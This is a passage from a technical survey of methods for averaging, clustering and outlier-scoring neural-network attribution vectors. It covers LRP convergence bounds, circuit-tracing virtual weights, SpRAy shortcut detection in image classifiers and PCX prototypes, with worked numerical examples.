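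They also compared circuits from seven versions of the method with a typical circuit. In one task on a small Llama model, replacing the sum over inputs with the median lowered the circuit's Jaccard index with the typical one from 0.571 to 0.086. The sum and median circuits each gave a different answer from the full model on 20% of the prompts, so this error rate can't be used to tell which summary was better. The median can change the result this much because it ignores scores that only a minority of inputs have. If 60% of inputs have scores of (2, 0) and 40% have (0, 2), the mean is (1.2, 0.8) but the median is (2, 0).

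Paraphrasing the prompts changed these circuits less than resampling did, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799. This is compatible with the template groups that Wu and colleagues found, because they compared circuits for individual prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from whole datasets, where differences between prompts could average out. An average can therefore be stable even when the circuits for individual inputs differ greatly.

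### Convergence of averaged LRP scores

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, study how quickly an average of attributions converges. They average over $m$ copies of one image, each altered by independent random colour changes or added noise, rather than over different images.

Their argument uses Hoeffding's inequality. If a score always lies between $z_l$ and $z_u$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its average over $m$ copies differs from its expected value by at most

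$$(z_u-z_l)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The error bound therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. The range of the scores still has to be bounded, and Binder and colleagues do this for a version of LRP that splits relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, giving the positive ones a total weight of $1+\beta$ and the negative ones $-\beta$. Relevance starts at 1 at the output, so each score is a share of the output's relevance.

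With $\beta=0$, only positive contributions count, and every score lies between 0 and 1. With $\beta>0$ and $n$ layers, the range is at most

$$2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}$$

Neither bound depends on the size of the network's weights, but the corresponding bound for gradients does. A third result covers another version of LRP, if negative contributions are not too large compared with positive ones. The basic LRP rule given earlier has no weight-independent bound.

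These guarantees are loose, so researchers still have to measure how many copies they need. For ten layers and $\beta=1$, the range is 786,432. For $\beta=0$ and 100 copies, the average is within 0.14 of its expected value with 95% probability, but one channel among 512 has an average share of only 0.002.

Binder and colleagues compared two independent averages over 25, 50 or 100 copies of each image, using 1,000 images and three image networks. The averages of squared gradients differed hundreds or thousands of times more than the averages of LRP scores, but much of this gap came from the scale of the numbers. After scaling each average to length 1, the difference for squared gradients was 2 to 5 times that for LRP with $\beta=0$. With $\beta=1$, LRP's advantage was smaller and sometimes disappeared. On one transformer, the other version of LRP converged more slowly than gradients.

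The bounds hold for every image, so the same inequality would apply to an average over randomly sampled images. It would guarantee only that the average converges. For the mixture of (2, 0) and (0, 2), the average converges to (1, 1).

### Dataset-wide weights in circuit tracing

The summaries so far describe contributions to the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also attribute internal features to earlier ones, then look for connections that hold across a dataset. They use a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but approximates a language model's MLPs. Each of its latents reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

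On one prompt, the contribution of a source latent $s$ to a later target $t$ is the source's activation times a weight. Part of this contribution passes through attention, where the weight depends on the prompt. The part that passes straight through the residual stream has the same weight for every prompt:

$$V_{st}=\Bigl\langle \sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell},\; e_t\Bigr\rangle$$

Here $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector the source writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction the target reads, and the sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. Ameisen and colleagues call $V_{st}$ a virtual weight.

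Ranking connections by virtual weight works poorly because of interference. The latents' directions overlap, so two latents can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together. For example, many of the largest virtual weights for a latent that promotes names of games linked it to unrelated concepts. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding this problem was their main reason for studying attributions on single prompts.

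One remedy is to multiply the virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting only occasions when the target is active. This gives the expected residual attribution (ERA):

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf 1(a_t>0)\,a_s\bigr]\,V_{st}$$

Weak activations often have no clear meaning, so a second version gives more weight to occasions when the target is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

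$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

Suppose a source has activations of (2, 2, 0, 0) on four inputs. One target has activations of (0, 0, 1, 1) and a virtual weight of 5, and another has activations of (1, 3, 0, 0) and a virtual weight of 0.5. The first target has an ERA and TWERA of 0 despite its larger virtual weight, because it is never active when the source is. The second has an ERA of 0.5 and a TWERA of 1. If the second target and its source were active a thousand times less often, its ERA would be a thousand times smaller but its TWERA would be unchanged. TWERA is therefore better for finding what drives a rare latent.

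Activations in the transcoder are never negative, so a residual contribution has the same sign on every input and can't cancel out when averaged, as +2 and −2 would. Averaging can still mix dependencies from different contexts. For example, a target may depend on one source in computer code and another in poetry, and its dataset-wide weights would include both.

Both measures omit contributions that pass through attention, and they handle inhibition badly. If a source latent always silences its target, the two are never active together, so both measures are 0, as they would be for an unrelated pair. One example of inhibition is in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where latents for familiar names suppress latents for being unable to answer. TWERA also does more than remove interference, because it gives high ranks to some connections with tiny virtual weights whose latents are often active together.

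These weights also describe the transcoder, which may work differently from the language model. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model matched the model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts.

Restricting the inputs is another way to reduce interference. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the latents active on at least ten of them, which left 2,931 latents in the 18-layer model. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For example, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted latents for sums ending in 5.

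TWERA has some predictive value on broader text. According to a later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, showing a language model each latent's highest-ranked targets modestly improved its predictions of which latents would have a steering effect on a prompt.

### The same predictions from retrained models

All these summaries describe one trained model, and another model can give the same labels but have different gradients. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves this for two-class classifiers that choose a label by the sign of a score. For any such classifier and almost any other bounded, continuous function $g$, one can construct a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first but has the gradients of $g$ everywhere except close to the boundary between the classes.

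The construction adds a constant to $g$ wherever the label is positive and subtracts one wherever it is negative, which doesn't change the gradient. For instance, $5+x_1$ and $5+x_2$ are both positive when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are between −1 and 1, so they give the same label, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is consistent with implementation invariance because the theorem requires only the labels to match, not the scores.

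Black and colleagues also trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets, changing only the random starting weights or leaving out one training example. They compared gradients at the input, not at an internal layer. On a small credit dataset, two networks with different starting weights shared on average only 1.4 of their five most important features for the same person, while the top five features for two different people in one network had 1.0 in common. On a larger census dataset, the averages were 4.2 and 2.3. For small pictures of clothing, gradient maps of the same picture from two networks were less similar, on a measure of visual structure, than maps of two different pictures from one network.

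The networks had similar accuracy but didn't always give the same label, so some of the differences in attribution may come from different predictions. Averaging attributions over an ensemble of networks made them more stable, but the average then explains the ensemble rather than any single network.

Averaging attribution vectors over retrained networks is harder at an internal layer, because channel 7 in one network may not correspond to channel 7 in another. The average pairwise cosine doesn't depend on channel order, so researchers can still compute it within each network and compare the results. If it varies widely between networks, a high value in one is weak evidence about the training method or the task.

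### From similar attributions to a shared computation

If two inputs have identical activations at every position of a layer through which all the information passes, the rest of the network does the same thing for both, because it is a fixed function of those activations. Identical attribution vectors mean only that the same units get the same credit under one method and baseline. The activations, the output's response to them and the earlier steps can all differ, as the earlier examples of opposite activations and of shape and colour detectors showed.

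Similar attributions can still help to predict behaviour. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied 13 language models on the same 2,000 arithmetic problems, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They compared the mean attribution vectors for these formats, keeping the 1% of MLP units with the highest mean scores for each format.

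| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard index with the units for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random selections of 1% would have an index of about 0.005, so even the Italian overlap is well above chance. An index of 0.145 means the two formats share about a quarter of their selected units. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English and Spanish, but the trend in Italian was not statistically significant.

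For each word problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the units selected for digits. The models almost always answered wrongly when this sum was low, and they were more likely to be right when it was high but still often failed. Using the same units therefore seems nearly necessary for success on these problems, but not sufficient. De Varda and colleagues also say that sharing units doesn't reveal what those units compute.

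Different attributions are weak evidence of different computations. Ameisen and colleagues tried twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The model may have many narrow latents that serve the same function in different contexts, which would make attribution vectors less similar than the computations they describe.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by having five small language models copy sequences of tokens that were either common or rare in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits by removing connections that had little effect on the output. Circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, but so did circuits from repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency.

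Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on tokens of other frequencies. Connections found for only one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most ranges alone achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between common and rare tokens also preserved the copying behaviour. This is compatible with the arithmetic results, because the copying circuits differed only outside a shared core that accounted for nearly all of their performance.

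Tests like these could miss real differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six models shown to use different components for the two rules, the same tests detected the difference. The researchers didn't compare token positions or features inside a component, so common and rare tokens could still differ at those levels.

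## Grouping inputs by their attribution vectors

Clustering attribution vectors can separate groups of inputs that an average mixes together, without anyone naming the groups in advance. Each cluster may correspond to a prediction strategy, a pattern of features the model relies on for a group of inputs. Researchers have used this method mostly to look for shortcuts in image classifiers.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

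The example of the source tag on horse photographs, mentioned at the start, comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The title refers to a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The study also introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a clustering method.

SpRAy first computes an LRP heatmap for each image in one class. It then adds up the scores within each cell of a 20 by 20 grid, so every image has a list of 400 numbers whatever its original size. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

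The next step is to build a graph with one node per image. The graph links two images if either is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, going by the distance between their lists. Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 6 for 500 images. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 for linked images and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds each image's number of links. The graph Laplacian is $L = D - W$. For any list $y$ that gives one number to each image,

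$$y^\top L\, y = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(y_i - y_j)^2$$

This sum is small when linked images get similar numbers. If the graph consists of separate pieces, giving every image in a piece the same number makes the sum zero, so $L$ has one zero eigenvalue per piece.

Suppose six images form two tight groups of three, and $k = 2$. Each image's nearest neighbours are the other two in its group, so the graph is two separate triangles. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the triangles changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one eigenvalue is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still indicates two groups. SpRAy uses this jump, the eigengap, to choose the number of clusters.

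The eigenvectors with small eigenvalues give each image a few coordinates, called its spectral embedding. In the example, the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.44 gives the images in one triangle the coordinates 0.46, 0.46 and 0.26, and those in the other triangle the negatives of these numbers. A clustering method such as k-means can easily separate the two triangles. A person then looks at the images and heatmaps in each cluster and decides whether what they have in common is a legitimate reason for the label.

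### The source tag and the padding

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that applies a linear classifier to statistics of small image patches. Both classified photographs from Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 classes. The researchers had already found the source tag by looking at individual heatmaps of the Fisher vector classifier, and SpRAy detected it again without using that earlier result.

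The eigenvalues for "horse" indicated four clusters. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other parts of riding competitions. In the remaining two, it lay on the source tag, which appears in about a fifth of the horse images. One of these contained upright photographs and the other wide ones, but the classifier used the same shortcut in both. They probably formed separate clusters because of the position problem, since fitting every heatmap to the same square grid puts the tag in a different place for each format.

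The same analysis gave a single group when applied to the photographs themselves or to the neural network's heatmaps. The clusters therefore reflect how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs, not just differences between the photographs. The two classifiers had nearly the same average precision on horses, 80.5% and 81.6%, so accuracy would not have revealed this. Removing the tag from a horse photograph made the Fisher vector classifier miss the horse, and adding the tag to a picture of a sports car made it detect a horse.

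In the SpRAy analysis, the eigenvalues for "aeroplane" also had several large gaps, and one cluster contained images whose relevance lay on the top and bottom borders. The researchers had missed this pattern when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network needed square inputs, so they had filled the space around each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, this produces plain blue strips.

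To test this, they made the images square in five other ways. All five lowered the average "aeroplane" score of aeroplane photographs, and random noise lowered it most. In photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue padding raised the score. It rose more for wide photographs, which are padded at the top and bottom, than for upright ones, which are padded at the sides. That matches the heatmaps, so the network was responding to plain strips in particular places rather than to unusual borders in general.

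### Larger datasets and deeper layers

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders and colleagues automated this step by clustering the spectral embedding in several ways and scoring how well the clusters separate. In one dimension, with $\mu_k$ the mean of cluster $k$ and $\mu$ the overall mean, the score is essentially

$$R = \frac{\sum_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i\in k} (y_i - \mu_k)^2}$$

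Clusters at (0, 2) and (8, 10) score 8, while clusters at (3, 5) and (5, 7) score 0.5. Averaging $R$ over the clusterings gives one number per class, which researchers can use to rank the classes for inspection.

Anders and colleagues manually inspected 103 ImageNet classes and judged which contained a suspicious feature. The score predicted their judgments well among the 20 highest-scoring classes, but little better than chance among 63 random classes and the 20 lowest-scoring ones. Some of the lowest-scoring classes did contain such a feature.

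Shortcuts also went undetected in a test with handwritten digits. Ten networks were each trained on data in which a fifth of the images of one digit had a distinctive colour. The separability score was high for six networks. It was close to zero for the network trained on coloured eights, although that network tended to label other coloured digits as eights. A low score therefore can't rule out a shortcut.

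Anders and colleagues next replaced the heatmaps with attributions at internal layers of VGG16. The laptop and swimming trunks examples described earlier come from this comparison. As with "laptop", the groups for "mountain bike" were clearest at the input, where the most distinct cluster had a grey border and a watermark. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of the 32 clusters at the best layer contained ordinary photographs of swimming trunks. The third showed men's upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't count as evidence for them.

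Anders and colleagues infer that simple artefacts stand out best near the input and complex ones at deeper layers. These examples fit that inference, since a border stays in the same place, as the rendered laptops do, while a torso varies in position and pose.

Pooling over positions could make the padding cluster disappear. A channel for plain blue surfaces may respond both to sky in the middle of a photograph and to padding at its edge, which would make the pooled scores similar. Heatmaps usually add up the scores for red, green and blue, which has a similar effect. Anders and colleagues kept them separate for the digits because colour was the shortcut they wanted to find.

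### Weighting activations by a heatmap

Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, cluster activations instead of attributions, but use an attribution to decide which positions count. They compute a Grad-CAM mask, scale its weights $m_p$ to sum to 1, and average the activation vectors $a_p$ over positions:

$$F = \sum_p m_p\, a_p$$

Suppose two images both have activations of (4, 0) in the hair and (0, 4) in the background. A plain average gives (2, 2) for both. If the mask puts 90% of its weight on the hair in one image and 90% on the background in the other, the weighted vectors are (3.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 3.6), so the two images no longer have the same vector.

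Like the weighted activations of Herdt and Otero Baguer, these vectors can include features that do not affect the output, so two images may be grouped because of such a feature.

Xuan and colleagues reduce the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data so that neighbours stay close together. To check the result, they take each image's ten nearest neighbours in the plane and compute two averages. One is the cosine similarity of the unweighted feature vectors. The other is the similarity of the Grad-CAM masks:

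$$A(M_i, M_j) = \frac{1}{\text{Wasserstein distance between } M_i \text{ and } M_j}$$

Mask similarity is the reciprocal of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the weight in one mask to turn it into the other. It can therefore exceed 1, and it depends on the unit of distance. The average similarity was 0.90 for features and 1.07 for masks. Compared with a map made from unweighted vectors, feature similarity was about the same and mask similarity was clearly higher. This is encouraging but not surprising, because the masks were used to compute the vectors. Mask similarity is also higher when the masks are in the same place, although the network can rely on the same object in different places in two images.

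Ten machine-learning practitioners tried the system on two classifiers. The first identified grey hair in photographs of celebrities with 98% accuracy. Some of its clusters centered on the hair, but others centered on mouths, eyes or backgrounds, and some contained mislabeled photographs. The second classifier separated waterbirds from landbirds and was trained on images in which 95% of the birds had the matching background of water or land. Several of its clusters centered on the background instead of the bird.

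Retraining on images with noise over the suspicious regions raised accuracy on the birds from 85.7% to 90.4% but hardly changed accuracy on hair colour. Xuan and colleagues did not compare this with adding the same amount of noise elsewhere, so part of the improvement on birds may have come from training with noise, whether or not the clusters were right. The practitioners also knew about the background bias beforehand, which makes finding it less impressive.

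### How well clusters match known shortcuts

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, ran SpRAy on five datasets in which they knew each image's value of the shortcut. They trained small image networks on two-class tasks. In the "symmetric" version of a dataset, 98% of one class had one value of the shortcut and 98% of the other class had the opposite value. In the "asymmetric" version, one class was evenly split between the two values and 98% of the other had a single value. Each dataset had 1,000 images, so the other 2% of a class formed a rare group of only 10. The exception was Follicles, a set of microscope images that they used unmodified, which had rare groups of over 100.

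The table gives the clusters that should correspond to the rare groups.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Images in the clusters | Share that belonged there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | Opacity of a watermark | No usable clusters | |
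| Blond hair, both versions | Gender | No usable clusters | |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Hospital's colour cast | 11, in one class only | 73% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Hospital's colour cast | 11 | 82% |
| Follicles | Follicle size | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |

Only the simplest dataset, with small squares on a plain background, gave consistently good clusters. The 20% for the watermark is far above the 2% expected by chance, but it means 24 of the 30 images were in the wrong group. In the evenly split class of Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, the two clusters were only 71% and 65% correct, compared with about 50% for guessing.

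These figures are optimistic, because Delzer and Bender knew which shortcut they were looking for. They tried many layers and settings and drew the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They doubt that someone who didn't know the shortcut could have found the same clusters.

The benchmark may also be too strict in some cases, because it records which images contain the shortcut but not how much the network used it. On the worst group of test images, the network for symmetric Squares was 2% accurate and the one for symmetric Blond was 38% accurate. The Blond network probably relied less on its shortcut, so its attributions were less likely to split by gender. They often split by background colour instead. In Camelyon17, a few images with a black bar formed the most conspicuous cluster. Either feature could be a real shortcut that the researchers hadn't planned, but they had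 no labels to check this.

The results only partly support the idea that simple artefacts separate best near the input. Background brightness in Squares separated most clearly at a middle layer. But the watermark, which was always in the same corner, and the colour cast usually gave the best clusters at the last or second-to-last layer tested.

Poor clusters can also weaken a later correction. One correction method uses labels for which images contain the shortcut to reduce a network's sensitivity to it. On symmetric Smiling, it raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 51.3% to 68.7% with true labels, but only to 57.0% with cluster labels. Chance affected these results because the validation data had only two images per rare group. On symmetric Squares, accuracy was 86.8% with the nearly perfect cluster labels and 79.6% with true labels.

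### Choices that create or hide groups

A nearest-neighbour graph can't isolate a group with $k$ or fewer members. If ten images share a shortcut and $k = 20$, each has at most nine neighbours in its own group and must link to at least 11 images outside it. If $k$ is very small, the graph can break into meaningless pieces. SpRAy's logarithmic rule suits small groups, but it's worth checking that a cluster still appears at a few other values of $k$.

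Automatic clustering almost never gave Delzer and Bender usable groups. They suspect this is because the groups differ so much in size, and an example with k-means supports this. Suppose 490 images are spread evenly between 0 and 10 on a line and ten more lie at 15. The correct grouping has a total squared distance to the cluster means of about 4,080. Splitting the large group in half and adding the ten images to the nearer half lowers the total to about 1,560. K-means minimises this total, so it favours the incorrect grouping. DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions separated by gaps, occasionally worked.

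A coherence threshold can also hide a small group. AttributionScanner adds clusters until the average cosine similarity between each image and its cluster's centre reaches a threshold, which is 0.8 in the case studies. If 90% of a cluster has the vector (1, 0) and 10% has (0, 1), the average is 0.91, so the cluster passes even though the two groups' vectors are orthogonal. The cluster would fail only if the minority made up nearly a quarter of it.

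Some features don't form groups. The watermark's opacity, for example, varied continuously, so any boundary between "faint" and "strong" is partly arbitrary. In such cases there may be no eigengap, even if the model relies heavily on the feature.

The distance measure affects the grouping because attribution vectors differ in size as well as direction. The vectors (10, 0) and (1, 0) attribute everything to the same channel, but their Euclidean distance is 9, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are only 1.4 apart. Euclidean distance would group the two small vectors together, whereas cosine similarity would group the two that use the same channel. For heatmaps, Euclidean distance also ignores how far apart two bright patches are. With four pixels in a row, (5, 0, 0, 0) is as far from (0, 5, 0, 0) as from (0, 0, 0, 5). The Wasserstein distance would treat the first pair as closer.

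Two-dimensional plots add their own distortions. Delzer and Bender found that UMAP drew sharper boundaries than t-SNE, another common method, but tended to split the majority group into several clumps. Someone who doesn't know how many strategies to expect could mistake each clump for a separate strategy. With t-SNE, the images often formed a smooth band ordered by the shortcut, with no clear place to divide it. SpRAy clusters the spectral embedding and uses the plot only for display, so a distorted plot doesn't change its clusters. AttributionScanner clusters the points in the two-dimensional plot with k-means, which always returns the requested number of regions.

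### Testing a cluster by changing the feature

Clusters of similar attributions suggest which feature to test. If the model relies on that feature, removing it from the cluster's images should lower the score for their class, and adding it to other images should raise that score. Comparing each edit with one of the same size that doesn't involve the feature helps to show that the score didn't change just because the image was altered.

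Anders and colleagues added suspected artefacts to validation images from 100 ImageNet classes. An uncorrected network's accuracy fell sharply when they added a jigsaw cutting pattern, but barely changed when they added a watermark found in a clearly separate cluster of garbage truck images. So a feature that produces a distinct cluster doesn't necessarily have a large effect on other images. But accuracy only reflects changes in the predicted label, so the watermark may still have raised the "garbage truck" logit in many images. Measuring the logit directly, as in the padding test, would show whether it did.

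Some features are hard to paste into a photograph but can be added at an internal layer instead. One cluster for "stole", a kind of shawl, showed stoles on mannequins. Anders and colleagues computed a concept vector for mannequin heads and added it to the activations of other images at an internal layer. With each image's logits scaled so that the largest has size 1, the average for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the average for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. Removing the direction again restored the averages to 0.87 and 0.11, but this is nearly guaranteed because they removed what they had just added. The first result is more informative because it shows that the direction promotes "stole", though it doesn't show that the direction represents only mannequin heads.

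Another "stole" cluster contained images with rounded corners that all showed the same person in the same blue stole. When Anders and colleagues removed this cluster's direction at an early layer, the corners lost relevance. When they removed it at a later layer, the blue stole lost relevance and the corners gained some. We can't tell from the cluster alone which of the two the network uses. Squaring off the corners in some copies of the images and changing the stole in others would test the two features separately.

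## Testing whether a new input is handled in the usual way

Clustering sorts inputs that researchers have already collected. To check a new input as it arrives, they can compare its attribution vector with those of trusted inputs, on which they believe the model works as intended. They fit a statistical distribution to the trusted vectors, then score each new vector by how badly it fits. A high score means the credit for the output is divided among features in an unusual way, even if the output looks normal.

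### Outlier scores

The simplest score is the Euclidean distance from the mean $\mu$ of the trusted vectors. It treats all directions alike, although trusted inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix $C$, which holds the variance of each score and the covariance of each pair:

$$d(r) = \sqrt{(r-\mu)^\top C^{-1} (r-\mu)}$$

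Suppose two channels' scores on trusted inputs have a mean of (4, 4), variances of 2 and a covariance of 1.8, so they usually rise and fall together. A new input with scores of (6, 6) is a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean but a Mahalanobis distance of 1.45, because trusted inputs vary a lot in that direction. An input with scores of (5, 3) has a Euclidean distance of 1.41 but a Mahalanobis distance of 3.16, because the two scores rarely move in opposite directions.

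One can also use the likelihood of the new vector under the fitted distribution. For a single Gaussian, this ranks inputs in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. A mixture of several Gaussians can describe trusted inputs that fall into groups:

$$p(r) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal N(r;\, \mu_i, C_i)$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ sum to 1. Suppose the trusted inputs are the earlier equal mixture of scores near (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. A single Gaussian fitted to these scores is centred at (1, 1), so a new input with those scores would look as ordinary as possible. Under a mixture of two Gaussians, the same input is 14 standard deviations from the nearest centre.

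The local outlier factor doesn't assume that the trusted vectors form a particular shape. It compares how densely the trusted vectors are packed around the new vector and around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a much higher value indicates an outlier. For example, a new vector at a distance of 1 from its neighbours is an outlier if those neighbours are 0.1 apart, but not if they are 1 apart.

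Researchers usually evaluate these scores by the AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the AUROC is 0.85 and both groups' scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary inputs catches about 43% of anomalies. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, fewer than 1% of the inputs flagged at that threshold are anomalies.

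### Prototypes of a class

Dreyer and colleagues apply this procedure to image networks in a method called Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). They compute LRP scores for the channels of one layer, sum them over positions, and divide by the sum of their absolute values:

$$\nu_j = \frac{R_j}{\sum_k |R_k|}$$

Scores of (10, −5, 5) become (0.5, −0.25, 0.25). As with other normalised scores, an image with the usual proportions but an unusually weak logit will not stand out.

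PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of each class's training images. The mean of each Gaussian is a prototype, a typical pattern of attributions for that class. Since the mean may not match any real image, PCX displays the training image whose vector is closest to it. A new image's score is its likelihood under the mixture for its predicted class.

Subtracting the nearest prototype from the new input's vector shows which features the network relied on more or less than usual. For one photograph of a flamingo, a water channel had more relevance than in the prototype and a red channel had less. For an ostrich behind a fence, a fence channel was highly relevant and channels for the shape of the head were missing. The network labelled both birds correctly, so an unusual attribution does not imply a wrong answer.

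Looking at one channel at a time can miss an unusual combination. With $\Delta = r - \mu$, the squared Mahalanobis distance splits into a term for each pair of channels:

$$d^2 = \sum_{j,k} \Delta_j\, (C^{-1})_{jk}\, \Delta_k$$

For the earlier input with scores (5, 3), the squared distance is 10. Each channel alone accounts for 2.63, and their combination accounts for the remaining 4.74.

### When the usual way is a shortcut

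The main limit of such tests is that a shortcut learned from the training set can count as typical. The most characteristic feature of the prototype for "carton" was the watermark of Chinese characters, the same shortcut that DRSA isolated in a subspace. An image that the network labels "carton" because of the watermark therefore counts as typical, while a clean photograph of a carton may count as less typical. Because PCX measures departures from the training set, someone has to inspect the prototypes before treating them as a standard.

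Dreyer and colleagues also found a group of "carton" images far from the prototype. These images showed cats sitting in cartons, and the network was using the cats as evidence for "carton". When the researchers increased the number of prototypes, one of the prototypes represented these cat images. A new photograph of a cat in a carton would then count as ordinary, so what the test can detect depends partly on the number of prototypes.

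Prototypes can expose mistakes in the labels too. Some images in the "tiger cat" class showed tigers, and some in the class for lacewings, a kind of insect, showed a butterfly with a similar name. The prototype nearest to one image of a sleeping tiger cat was a tiger.

### Results for image networks

Dreyer and colleagues tested outlier detection on seven families of animals in ImageNet, such as terriers, snakes and primates. For each family, they fitted the distribution to eight classes and treated five others as outliers, repeating this with seven random choices of classes. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage, averaged over layers.

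| Vectors | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
| Gradient times activation | 70.4 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| LRP, only positive contributions in convolutional layers | 65.6 | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| Activations, mean over positions | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| Activations, maximum over positions | 54.3 | 57.7 | 57.3 |

Attributions gave clearly better results than activations on all three networks. The choice of distribution mattered less, since replacing the Gaussian mixture with k-means and Euclidean distance lowered the LRP results only to 69.0, 76.7 and 77.6. These figures are averages over layers, and later layers generally gave better results.

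Part of the advantage may come from information about the network's choice of class, which the attribution vectors contain and the activation vectors lack. An LRP vector divides credit for the logit of one class, so it can differ between two images even when their activations are identical. With activations of (1, 1), for example, a class with weights (5, 0) gets attributions of (5, 0), and a class with weights (0, 5) gets (0, 5). A comparison with the logits alone would show how much of the advantage this information explains.

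In a second test, with outliers from unrelated datasets, Dreyer and colleagues did compare PCX with methods that use only the network's output. One uses the highest class probability. Another, Energy, combines all the logits into one number dominated by the largest ones. The table gives average AUROCs for networks trained on CUB-200 (photographs of 200 kinds of bird), CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet.

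| Method | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance of activations | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |
| PCX, Euclidean distance | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |

PCX did best on birds, while Energy was slightly better on the other two datasets. Most of Energy's shortfall on birds came from EfficientNet, where it averaged 70.8. On VGG and ResNet it averaged 95.7, compared with 98.5 for PCX. Energy also needs neither trusted inputs nor a fitted distribution, so detection alone is a weak reason to prefer PCX.

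The better reason to use PCX is that it can help explain its own mistakes. One blurred image from an unrelated dataset passed as an ordinary "Windsor tie". Its vector matched a prototype in which a channel for blur was highly relevant, because many training images of ties have low resolution. The energy score would not have revealed that the network uses blur as evidence for a tie.

### The cost of a full covariance

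A covariance matrix for $D$ channels has $D(D+1)/2$ free entries. For 512 channels this is 131,328 entries, and ImageNet has only about a thousand training images per class. A mixture of eight Gaussians per class has more than a million free covariance entries, with about 125 images to fit each Gaussian.

Errors in the estimated covariance matrix matter because the Mahalanobis distance and the likelihood use its inverse. Suppose 512 independent scores all have a true variance of 1. By a standard result on random matrices, the variances estimated from 1,000 images would range from about 0.08 to 2.9 along the estimated matrix's principal directions. The inverse then gives the direction with the lowest estimate about 12 times too much weight, so small, meaningless differences along it could make new inputs look anomalous.

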